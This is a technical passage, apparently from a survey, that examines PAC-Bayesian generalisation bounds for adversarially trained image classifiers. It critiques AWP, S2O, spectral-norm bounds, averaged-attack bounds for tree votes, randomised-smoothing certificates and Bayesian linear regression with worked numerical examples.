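| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 69.15% | 72.69% | 65.93% | 72.08% |

On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, AWP raised the last checkpoint's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a separate run with a smaller weight perturbation, it raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39%. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation did not beat the best checkpoint of plain AT.

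*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. The table partly supports this, since the gains at the last checkpoint (6 to 11 points) are about twice those at the best one (3.5 to 6 points). But early stopping alone would not have produced the gains at the best checkpoint. The paper also found that small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it considerably. Its explanation is that a network has limited capacity and must give up some robustness to attacks on images to withstand large changes to its weights.

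Wu and colleagues also report results against AutoAttack for the larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10. MART is an adversarial loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, and RST adds unlabelled images to the training data.

| Method | Clean, without → with AWP | PGD-20, without → with AWP | AutoAttack, without → with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07 → 85.57% | 56.10 → 58.14% | 52.60 → 54.04% |
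| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36% | 56.33 → 59.27% | 53.08 → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43% | 58.56 → 60.68% | 51.10 → 54.23% |
| RST | 89.69 → 88.25% | 62.60 → 63.73% | 59.53 → 60.05% |

AWP's gains persist under the stronger attack, so they do not come merely from making PGD less effective. The gain for RST is only half a point, however, and clean accuracy falls by 1.4 points. The comparison is also weakened because Wu and colleagues compare their AutoAttack results with leaderboard figures for published models, whose training may differ in some details from their own runs. They also define "best" as the highest test robustness that any checkpoint reached against a given attack. This selects checkpoints on the test images and inflates the figures both with and without AWP.

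### The worst case in place of the average

Wu and colleagues did not derive AWP from a PAC-Bayesian bound. After all four NeurIPS reviewers complained that the submission lacked theoretical support, Wu and colleagues gave a PAC-Bayesian argument in their reply and included it in the published paper. The meta-review praised the reply, though one reviewer said the theory was hard to verify from the reply alone.

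The argument starts from the square-root bound for a network with Gaussian noise $u$ on its weights. It splits the expected training loss into the loss without noise and the increase due to noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\hat R(\theta+u) = \hat R(\theta) + \big\{\mathbb{E}_u\hat R(\theta+u)-\hat R(\theta)\big\}.$$

Wu and colleagues set the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise to a fixed multiple of $\|\theta\|$, which makes the square-root term constant. They then replace the average over $u$ with the maximum, which is at least as large, so minimising the maximum lowers an upper limit on the bound.

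This argument has two gaps. First, the prior has the same variance as the noise, so its variance depends on the learned weights. The theorem holds in that case only if the analyst chooses the variance from a list fixed in advance. Second, Gaussian noise is unbounded, whereas AWP searches only a small region. In a network with $N$ weights, the noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt N$, so AWP's region must extend at least about that far for its maximum to cover typical noise.

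The second requirement is very costly. If $\sigma\sqrt N = \rho\|\theta\|$, the divergence is

$$\frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{N}{2\rho^2}.$$

For PreAct ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, $\rho=0.005$ gives a divergence of 220 billion. With 50,000 training images, the square-root penalty is nearly 1,500, even though the error rate cannot exceed 1.

Random noise could be much larger than AWP's perturbation and do the same damage. Wu and colleagues found that random changes clearly raised a trained network's adversarial loss only when they were as large as the weights themselves (a relative size of 1), while changes in AWP's direction raised it far more at 0.005. Noise of relative size 0.3 would have a divergence of about 61 million, 3,600 times smaller than at 0.005, and a penalty of about 25. The bound would still be vacuous, but much tighter than one that limits the noise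 to the worst-case size of 0.005.

To second order, a random weight change of length $r$ raises the loss on average by $r^2/2$ times the average curvature. At a minimum, the worst change of the same length raises it by $r^2/2$ times the largest curvature. If one of 1,000 weights has curvature 10 and the rest have none, the worst-case increase is 1,000 times the average increase. Away from a minimum, the worst case also includes a first-order term, $r\|\nabla\hat R\|$, which averages to zero for random changes. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) therefore penalises steep slopes as well as curvature, and for small $r$ the slope matters more.

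In exchange, AWP affects training much more strongly than random weight perturbations do. Wu and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations, at relative sizes from 0.0001 to 2. Robust accuracy hardly changed at sizes up to 0.3, but it fell from 0.6 upward because the networks could no longer fit the attacked training images. AWP improved robust accuracy at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01.

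### S2O: correlated weights

Second-order statistics optimisation (S2O) instead penalises estimated correlations between weights. The Gaussian posteriors considered so far add independent noise to each weight, but *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) allows correlations within a layer, though not between layers. The extended version, *S2O* (2026), uses a newer bound from Xiao and colleagues, which lacks the attack-dependent factor that made the 2022 bound looser.

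Let the noise on every weight have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\Gamma_l$ be the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, with ones on its diagonal. If the prior has the same variance and no correlations, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12\sum_l\ln\det\Gamma_l.$$

The determinant is 1 for independent noise and smaller otherwise. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.19, which adds 0.83 to the divergence.

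Correlations also matter through the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound covers a fixed network rather than a randomised one, so its proof requires that weight noise rarely changes the class scores by more than a set margin $\mu$. When the noise on many weights moves together, it can change the scores more. The proof must then use a smaller $\sigma$, which raises the first term of the divergence. For a ReLU network with $n$ layers, images of length at most $B$ and $\ell_2$ attacks of size $\varepsilon$, the result has the form

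$$\text{robust test error} \le \text{margin training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2c^2\Phi-\sum_l\ln\det\Gamma_l+\ln(nm/\tau)}{\mu^2m}}\right).$$

The margin training error also counts correct predictions whose margin is less than $\mu$. The term $c$ depends on the network's size. The factor $\Phi$ combines the norms of the weight matrices with the spectral norms of two smaller matrices, which summarise the correlations between the rows and between the columns of each layer's noise.

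### From the bound to a penalty on features

Computing these determinants and spectral norms at every training step would take too long, so *S2O* replaces them with the squared Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix, the sum of its squared entries. Reducing this norm shrinks the correlations overall. The paper proves that this raises the determinant and lowers the spectral norm when all correlations in a layer are equal. For other matrices, it relies on a simulation with 10,000 random 9-by-9 correlation matrices.

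The link between the Frobenius norm and the determinant can fail when correlations are unequal. A 9 by 9 matrix with every correlation equal to 0.3 has a squared Frobenius norm of 15.5 and a determinant of 0.196. If one pair of weights has a correlation of 0.99 and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the squared norm is only 11.0, but the determinant is 0.020. The second matrix is therefore better by the Frobenius norm but worse by the determinant term in the bound.

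The correlations themselves come from the Laplace approximation, which takes the inverse of the loss's Hessian as the covariance of the weights. For one image, a layer's Hessian is a Kronecker product, a large matrix built from every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of another:

$$H_l = a_{l-1}a_{l-1}^\top\otimes\mathcal H_l.$$

Here $a_{l-1}$ is the vector of activations entering the layer, and $\mathcal H_l$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before its activation function. Averaging $H_l$ over images would require storing the whole matrix, which takes terabytes for a layer with 1,000 neurons. S2O instead averages the two factors separately and multiplies the results, although the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

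S2O then keeps only the activation factor. It inverts the average of $a_{l-1}a_{l-1}^\top$, rescales the inverse to have ones on its diagonal, and calls the result $A$. The training objective is

$$\hat R(\theta)+\alpha\big(\|A_x\|_F^2+\|A_{x'}\|_F^2\big),$$

with one matrix from clean images and one from attacked images. For two features whose average squares are 1 and whose average product is 0.5, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ are $-0.5$ and the squared norm is 2.5. It would be 2 if the average product were zero. Rescaling a feature does not change $A$, so a network cannot lower this penalty just by shrinking its features. To save time, the experiments compute the penalty at the last layer only.

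The steps from the bound to this objective have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Determinant in the divergence | Exact for Gaussian distributions |
| Bound with determinants and spectral norms | Theorem, up to constants |
| True correlations are a blend of those for clean and attacked images | Assumption |
| Frobenius norm in place of determinants and spectral norms | Proof for equal correlations, simulation otherwise |
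| Inverse Hessian as covariance | Laplace approximation |
| Separate averages of the two Kronecker factors | Approximation |
| Activation factor and last layer only | Practical simplification |

*S2O* also checks the outcome of the whole chain in a trained PreAct ResNet-18, where the penalty reduced the spectral norms and increased the determinant. Both changes appeared in the Laplace estimate and in a second estimate based on noisy copies of the network after further training. This is evidence that the penalty reduces correlations, but it does not show that the reduction is why robustness improved.

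### S2O's results

With PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, AT reached 82.41% clean accuracy and 52.77% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adding S2O raised these to 83.65% and 55.11%, and increased training time by 19%, from 309 to 368 seconds per epoch. Leaving out the clean-image matrix reduced the time to 340 seconds and gave 82.89% clean accuracy and 55.02% under PGD. Under the same kind of attack, S2O raised robust accuracy from 28.02% to 30.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.91% to 64.83% on SVHN.

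A test of different penalty weights gives a less favourable picture:

| $\alpha$ | Clean | PGD, training | PGD, test | Gap (points) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AT) | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 83.43% | 60.27% | 54.59% | 5.68 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
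| 0.4 | 82.54% | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At $\alpha=0.1$, the setting used for the main result, PGD accuracy rises by 2.3 points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.2. At 0.3, the default in most of the other experiments, PGD accuracy is 1.5 points above AT and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.6 points below it. The penalty therefore appears to make PGD less effective as well as the network more robust. The narrower gap between training and test accuracy can also be misleading. At $\alpha=0.4$, the gap is 4.1 points smaller than for AT, but 3.9 of those points come from lower accuracy on the training images.

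*S2O* also combines the penalty with TRADES and AWP. The AutoAttack results are:

| Network and data | TRADES | TRADES+S2O | TRADES+AWP | TRADES+AWP+S2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 29.9% |

AWP improves TRADES more than S2O does in all three rows. Adding S2O to AWP improves the result by 0.7 and 1.4 points in two rows and lowers it by 0.3 in the third, although PGD accuracy there rises from 59.67% to 61.12%. An accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of half a point, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

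Five epochs of fine-tuning with S2O raised the AutoAttack accuracy of stronger models, trained with a million synthetic images, from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.0% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100. The comparison is with the original models, so the extra training alone might account for gains this small. S2O helped more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of two vision transformers from 64.2% to 66.4% and from 60.2% to 63.6%.

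### Which penalty minimises the bound?

Wang and colleagues describe AWP as "only loosely connected" to the PAC-Bayesian bound, because it replaces the average loss with a maximum and the square-root term with a constant. They also criticise S2O for approximating a complicated term with a Frobenius norm. In their view, neither method minimises the bound directly, probably because of the square root, whereas their own method does.

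Using the worst case weakens the connection much more than the square-root term does, as the divergence of 220 billion shows. The square-root term matters less because it is constant in AWP's argument.

S2O has a more basic difficulty, which follows from its theorem. The bound covers a fixed network, and the noise is only a device in the proof. The analyst can therefore choose independent noise for any trained network, whatever correlations the Laplace approximation suggests. Independent noise is always the best choice for a given $\sigma$, because it gives the largest determinant and the smallest spectral norms. Reducing the estimated correlations does not improve the bound already obtained with independent noise.

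Correlations do matter for the bound on a randomised classifier, but they can have the opposite effect. If the posterior may be any Gaussian, the exact curvature penalty from the linear bound becomes $\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\det(I+\beta\sigma_0^2H)$. Suppose $\beta\sigma_0^2=1$ and $H$ is a two-by-two Hessian with diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4. The determinant in the penalty is then 20, with a logarithm of 3.00, compared with 36 and 3.58 if the off-diagonal entries are zero. Removing the correlations while keeping each weight's curvature the same therefore loosens this bound, but leaves the trace penalty unchanged.

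Trace-of-Hessian regularisation has the closest theoretical link to a bound, but its algorithm relies on a second-order approximation and penalises only the last layer, with a coefficient chosen by experiment. AWP perturbs every layer and measures the actual loss at the perturbed weights, so it needs no Taylor expansion and negative curvature cannot cancel positive curvature. Wang and colleagues' criticism is fair as a comparison of derivations, but much weaker as a comparison of the algorithms used in practice.

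The claim made for an earlier penalty on weight correlation was more modest. A 2020 reply to NeurIPS reviewers agreed that PAC-Bayes "can only provide partial theoretical support to a regulariser" and relied on experiments for the rest.

The most direct method would be to train on the term in the bound, which is the average adversarial loss under random weight noise. Wu and colleagues tested random perturbations, which come close to this, and found no improvement in robustness at any size. A single random direction gives a noisy estimate of the average, and the paired noise that Zhang and colleagues used in ordinary training might give a better one. But Wu and colleagues also found that random noise barely raised the adversarial loss until the noise was large, so even the exact average might provide little training signal.

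## Bounds whose value can be computed: spectral norms, averaged attacks and smoothed networks

The PAC-Bayesian argument for AWP adds a penalty of nearly 1,500 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless as a guarantee. Bounds for fixed networks are also too large by many orders of magnitude. Researchers have obtained useful values for randomised classifiers and majority votes, either by averaging over attacks or by adding noise to the images.

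### From a random network to a fixed one

Neyshabur and colleagues derived a bound for a single fixed network from the PAC-Bayesian theorem, and Xiao and colleagues build on their method. The margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin is an error. The method adds random noise to the weights, small enough that at least half of the draws change no image's margin by $\mu/2$ or more, and keeps only those draws.

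If the fixed network misclassifies a new image, every noisy network that we kept has a margin below $\mu/2$ on it. The PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds how often a kept network has such a small margin on new images by how often it does on training images, plus a penalty. Whenever a kept network's margin on a training image is below $\mu/2$, the fixed network's margin on that image is below $\mu$. The fixed network's test error is therefore at most the share of training images on which its margin is below $\mu$, plus the penalty. Discarding up to half of the draws adds little to the penalty, since it roughly doubles the divergence at most.

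The penalty depends on how much noise the network tolerates. For a ReLU network with $n$ layers, weight matrices $W_l$ and images of length at most $B$, changes $U_i$ to the layers alter a margin by at most

$$2eB\prod_{l=1}^{n}\|W_l\|_2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The earlier layers can stretch the image by up to the product of their spectral norms before it reaches $U_i$, and the later layers can stretch the resulting error again. The factor $e$ covers changes to all layers at once, each at most $1/n$ of that layer's norm. A network with large spectral norms tolerates only very small noise, which makes the divergence large.

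### The attack term and how to remove it

Under attack, a change of weights also changes the worst perturbation. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, dealt with this by comparing the outputs of the two networks, each on its own adversarial image. For a one-step attack that moves the image a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the loss, the difficulty is that a gradient close to zero can reverse direction after a tiny change in the weights. They therefore assumed that the gradient has length at least $\kappa$ at every image near the data. In the form that Xiao and colleagues give, this multiplies the network's complexity by $1+C$, where

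$$C = \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\left(\prod_{l=1}^{n}\|W_l\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\right).$$

For ten layers of spectral norm 2 and $\kappa=\varepsilon$, $C$ is $1{,}024\times2{,}046$, or about 2.1 million. $C$ grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero, and a successful network is likely to have a small $\kappa$ because the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero where the network is confident and correct. The guarantee also covers only the attack in question, and Farnia and colleagues needed separate versions for multi-step and Wasserstein-based attacks.

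Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two networks' worst margins instead of their outputs. Suppose changing the weights alters the margin at any fixed image by at most 0.1, and the original network's worst margin within the permitted region is 0.3. At the image where that worst margin occurs, the new network has a margin of at most 0.4, so its own worst margin is also at most 0.4. By the same argument with the networks exchanged, it is at least 0.2. The worst margin therefore changes by at most 0.1, however far apart the two adversarial images are. The proof needs no assumption about gradients.

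With $h$ for the largest number of neurons in a layer, the resulting bound under $\ell_2$ attacks, which S2O extends to correlated noise, is

$$\text{robust test error} \le \text{robust margin training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2n^2h\ln(nh)\,\Phi+\ln(nm/\tau)}{\mu^2m}}\right),$$

$$\Phi = \prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}.$$

The attack appears only in $B+\varepsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Xiao and colleagues measure $B$ and $\varepsilon$ in that norm and multiply their sum by the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10 with colour values between 0 and 1, an attack with $\varepsilon=8/255$ raises this factor by 3%, from 55.4 to 57.2. The attack therefore has almost no direct effect on the bound, although it lowers accuracy by tens of percentage points.

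### How loose the norm bounds are

In the earlier example of ten layers with spectral norm 2, the product of the norms is 1,024, and its square is about one million. The sum in $\Phi$ is at least 10, because a matrix's Frobenius norm is never below its spectral norm. With 50,000 images, $B+\varepsilon=1$ and $\mu=1$, the square root is at least 14.5 even without the factor $n^2h\ln(nh)$. For layers 500 neurons wide, including that factor raises this lower bound to about 9,450. If the spectral norms were 1 and the margin stayed the same, it would still be 9.2.

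Xiao and colleagues report bound values above $10^9$ for VGG convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and call this looseness the main limitation of their work. Their version for residual networks replaces $\|W_l\|_2$ with $\|W_l\|_2+1$, so ten layers of norm 2 give a squared product of $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion.

They nevertheless found that the spectral complexity $\Phi$ was much larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they suggest that this likely contributes to the larger robust generalisation gap. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the bound does little to support it. A bound of $10^9$ allows any gap between 0 and 1, so a tenfold difference between two such bounds cannot be used to predict how the gaps differ.

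As a training objective, the bound favours small spectral norms. Spectral normalisation, named in the title of Farnia and colleagues' paper, controls those norms by rescaling the weight matrices, but rescaling alone does not improve the bound. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving all the weights divides every score and margin by 1,024. The squared product of norms and $\mu^2$ then fall by the same factor, so the bound does not change. Constraining the norms improves the bound only if the network learns to keep large margins under the constraint.

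### Averaging over perturbations

Viallard and colleagues obtain much smaller values by changing both the classifier and the loss. Their classifier is a weighted majority vote of decision trees on a two-class task, and $Q$ is the list of voting weights. This keeps the divergence small. For example, if the prior weights 100 trees equally, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln100\approx4.6$ for any posterior.

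Averaged attacks draw random perturbations from a distribution chosen separately for each image, instead of using the worst perturbation. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that one random perturbation makes the vote wrong. The averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of several does. Neither can exceed the worst-case risk, and both can be far below it. Suppose that 1% of the drawn perturbations are harmful for every image. The averaged risk is then 1%, the averaged-max risk with 100 draws is about 63%, and the worst-case risk is 100%. An averaged guarantee of 1% would therefore give no protection against an attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation.

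Viallard and colleagues also prove that the worst-case risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed images and the worst-case ones. Adding this distance to a bound on the averaged risk would therefore give a bound on the worst-case risk, but Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* that the distance is very hard to estimate in practice.

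The bound for the averaged risk limits the divergence between training and test risk by

$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\tau}\right].$$

The bound applies to the average risk of the individual voters, and twice its value is an upper bound on the risk of the majority vote. The number of perturbed copies doesn't appear in the bound, so 100 copies of each of 5,000 images still count as 5,000 examples.

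Training has two stages. The first uses about 7,000 images to train the trees and a prior over them. The second fixes the trees and adjusts their voting weights by gradient descent on the bound itself, using another 5,000 images. Viallard and colleagues use the same 5,000 images to pick the best of the 20 first-stage epochs, so the guarantee must allow for a choice among 20 priors. A union bound accounts for this by adding only $\ln20\approx3$ to the divergence.

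The distribution of perturbations must not depend on the final vote. Viallard and colleagues therefore run 20 steps of PGD against the prior vote, then add small uniform noise to the result to produce 100 variants. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 and trees that vote only $-1$ or $+1$, they report these results:

| Perturbations in training | Averaged error | Its bound | Error under PGD | Averaged-max error | Its bound |
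|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% | 32.5% | 80.1% |
| Uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 53.1% |
| PGD plus noise | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% |

The errors are test errors. The first three numeric columns are for votes trained on the averaged bound, and the last two are for votes trained on the averaged-max bound.

All six bounds are below 100%, but three are above the 50% error of random guessing. The bounds in the last row are informative. The averaged-max bound contains an extra term that is small only if the same perturbation fools all the trees. When the trees could give any vote between $-1$ and $+1$, this term raised the bound in the last row to 139%.

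In the first row, the averaged error is higher than the error under PGD, although an average cannot exceed the worst case. Either PGD missed harmful perturbations, or the added noise carried some variants slightly beyond the permitted radius. Viallard and colleagues note that their bounds lie above the measured PGD errors and conclude that the bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees for the classical adversarial risk. The observation is encouraging but does not establish such guarantees, because the theorem covers random perturbations aimed at the prior vote, and a real attacker would aim at the final one.

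Viallard and colleagues directly minimised a robust PAC-Bayesian bound, for the averaged risk, a year before Wang and colleagues claimed to be the first to do so. In one respect Viallard and colleagues did so more literally, since they ran gradient descent on the value of the bound, while trace-of-Hessian regularisation minimises an approximation with tuned coefficients. Wang and colleagues could still claim novelty for an objective that is based on the worst-case loss and trains all the weights of a large neural network.

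### Smoothing the images as well as the weights

The remaining obstacle to a worst-case guarantee is computing the maximum over perturbations of the training images. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023) examine this problem in a workshop paper, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, starting from the standard theorem applied to the adversarial error. Sampling networks from $Q$ estimates the average over $Q$, but PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and exact programs are too slow for large networks.

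Their solution is randomised smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_x$ to every input value many times over and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let $p$ be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that receive this class. If $p$ is above one half, no $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than

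$$r = \sigma_x\,z(p)$$

can change the answer, where $z(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The reason is that moving the image by a distance $r$ merely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and such a shift can lower $z(p)$ by at most $r/\sigma_x$. With $\sigma_x=0.5$, a share of 90% gives a certified radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

Mustafa and colleagues count a training image as an error if the smoothed network mislabels it or if its certified radius is below $\varepsilon$. This certified error is never lower than the true adversarial error. Since it is again one number per image, it fits into the standard theorem:

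$$\mathbb{E}_Q R \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\text{certified training error},\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\tau)}{m}\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(a,c)$ is the largest error rate whose divergence from $a$ is at most $c$. The classifier now has noise on its weights, which PAC-Bayes requires, and separate noise on the image, which smoothing adds.

The procedure for computing the certificate is:

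1. Draw 300 networks from $Q$.
2. For each network and training image, classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
3. Classify 10,000 further noisy copies and compute a lower confidence limit for the share of that class. The limit is too high with probability at most 0.001.
4. Count an error if the class is wrong, the limit is at most one half, or the certified radius is below $\varepsilon$.
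5. Raise the resulting error rate to allow for failed confidence limits, for the use of only 300 networks, and for the divergence between $Q$ and $P$.

The whole certificate fails with probability at most 3%. On CIFAR-10, training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

The allowance for using only 300 networks is larger than the theorem in the main text implies. That theorem divides the relevant term by the number of images, while the version in the appendix divides it by the number of networks. The appendix is right, because this step samples networks. For a certified error of 40%, dividing by 300 networks raises the limit to 49.4%, while dividing by 15,000 images would raise it to only 41.3%. If the experiments used the number of images, the reported certificates are several percentage points too low. Drawing more networks would shrink the correct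 allowance.

### Training the smoothed network

The prior again comes from a first round of training. On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues trained its mean on 70% of the images and used the other 30% to learn the posterior and compute the certificate. On MNIST they split the images evenly. The prior and posterior are both Gaussians with independent weights.

To train the posterior, each step draws one network from $Q$ and four noisy copies of every image. Ten steps of PGD then look for a perturbation that raises the loss of the averaged prediction. The training objective is a form of the bound that gradient descent can handle easily:

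$$\left(\sqrt{\hat L+K}+\sqrt{K}\right)^2, \qquad K = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\tau)}{2m},$$

where $\hat L$ is the cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

The resulting certificates are non-vacuous on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and barely exceed the certified error on test images. The difference between the bound and the certified training error is similar for the two networks, although the MNIST network has about 4.8 million parameters and the CIFAR-10 network has 41 million. Adversarial training lowered the certified error without widening that difference much, although Mustafa and colleagues had expected it to widen because fitting attacked images is harder.

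The trained prior makes this possible. With 15,000 images and a certified training error of 40%, the divergence must stay below about 290 for the bound to exceed that error by no more than ten percentage points, and 290 is very small for a network with 41 million weights. When Mustafa and colleagues used a prior that did not depend on data, the CIFAR-10 posterior did no better than random guessing. The prior can also fit its own training images too closely. Without dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), it often reached almost zero error on those images, while the posterior's error stayed at about 50%. The best dropout rate was 20%. Training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge when the prior variance exceeded 0.015.

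Smoothing matters for accuracy as well as for computing the certificate. Mustafa and colleagues prove that weight noise raises the expected adversarial loss of a linear classifier. An $\ell_2$ attacker can lower a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector, and random noise usually makes that vector longer. For 3,072 weights with a total length of 1, noise of standard deviation 0.05 increases the typical length to about 2.9, which nearly triples the attacker's effect. Noise added to the image, by contrast, limits the attacker's influence whatever the weights are.

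In the CIFAR-10 experiments, fixed networks without smoothing had a higher error under PGD than the certified error of the smoothed networks, even though PGD understates adversarial error and certification overstates it. Adding smoothing only after ordinary training gave no reasonable certificates.

The guarantee holds only up to a limited radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the exact lower confidence limit for that label's share is 0.9993, so no image can have a certified radius above 1.60 with $\sigma_x=0.5$, or above 0.80 with $\sigma_x=0.25$. This fits the reported results, in which the smaller noise gave better bounds against weak attacks but those bounds collapsed from a radius of 0.7. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 colour value by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, which is beyond both limits, so these certificates do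 not cover the attacks used in most comparisons of AT and TRADES. Mustafa and colleagues also standardise the images, and if they measure the radius afterwards, it corresponds to an even smaller change in colour. The certificates apply only to the smoothed, randomised classifier, which must classify many noisy copies of each image.

Mustafa and colleagues compare their bound with the norm bound of Xiao and colleagues, which has the product of spectral norms where theirs has $1/\sigma_w$, the inverse of the standard deviation of the weight noise. For a fixed network, the proof requires noise so small that it cannot disturb the margin on any possible image. A randomised network can use as much noise as its measured training error allows, which is usually far more.

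### Certificates for Bayesian linear regression

In linear regression, the worst perturbation has an exact formula, so a certificate needs neither PGD nor smoothing. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study predictions $\theta^\top x$ under $\ell_2$ attacks on $x$. The attacker does most damage by moving $x$ along $\theta$, which increases the prediction error from $|y-\theta^\top x|$ to

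$$|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2.$$

If the coefficient vector has length 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attack raises an error of 0.5 to 0.7, which almost doubles the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49. Sabanayagam and colleagues define the robust posterior as the Gibbs posterior for this adversarial loss. The robust posterior gives less weight to long coefficient vectors than the ordinary Bayesian posterior does, because a longer vector lets the attacker increase the error more.

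They derive PAC-Bayesian certificates for both posteriors, with and without an attack. Squared error is unbounded, so the proofs rely on a sub-gamma condition on the tails of the loss. The proofs also use the equivalent of $\beta=m$ in the linear bound, which leaves a term that does not shrink as the sample size grows. That term depends on the length of the true coefficient vector and the variance of the noise in $y$. Both are known in a simulation, but using the bound on real data requires assuming limits for them.

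The certificate for the ordinary posterior under attack has a further weakness. One of its terms has the denominator

$$\sigma^2-2m\varepsilon^2\sigma_0^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance. The denominator falls to zero as $m$ increases. With $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\sigma_0^2=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this happens at about 556 examples, and the certificate is useless beyond that point. The certificate for the robust posterior has no such term if the attack radius is the same in training and testing.

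Sabanayagam and colleagues checked the certificates on synthetic data with five features and between 10 and 10,000 examples. The bounds held, though the researchers acknowledge that the values may look conservative. A vacuous value is harder to recognise here than for an error rate, because the loss has no maximum.

On seven real datasets, they compared test losses instead. Under attacks with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust posterior had a lower loss than the ordinary one on all seven, for instance 1.218 against 1.254 on a dataset for predicting the age of abalone. Some differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. Without an attack, the ordinary posterior was slightly better on five datasets.

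### Training objectives and certificates

Even Mustafa and colleagues train on a different objective from the bound they certify. During training they use cross-entropy instead of the error rate, PGD instead of the true maximum and four noisy copies instead of thousands, and they multiply the divergence by 0.1. After training, they compute the certificate with the certified error and the full divergence. The certificate is still valid because the theorem holds for every $Q$, however training produced it.

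Anyone could do the same for a network trained with trace-of-Hessian regularisation, AWP or S2O by placing a Gaussian around the trained weights, smoothing the classifier and running the certification procedure. Neither the approximations in the penalty nor the tuning of its weight on the training images would matter. The difficult part is choosing the prior, which must come from other data and still lie close to the trained weights.

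A flat loss would help here, because a network whose certified error tolerates larger noise gets a better certificate. If $P$ and $Q$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their centres are a distance of 1 apart, the divergence is 200 for $\sigma=0.05$ and 50 for $\sigma=0.1$. A low training objective does not by itself establish this tolerance, because the objective contains a PGD loss and a local estimate of curvature. A good certificate also requires a small divergence. When Mustafa and colleagues removed the divergence from their objective, the training error improved but the certificates became vacuous.

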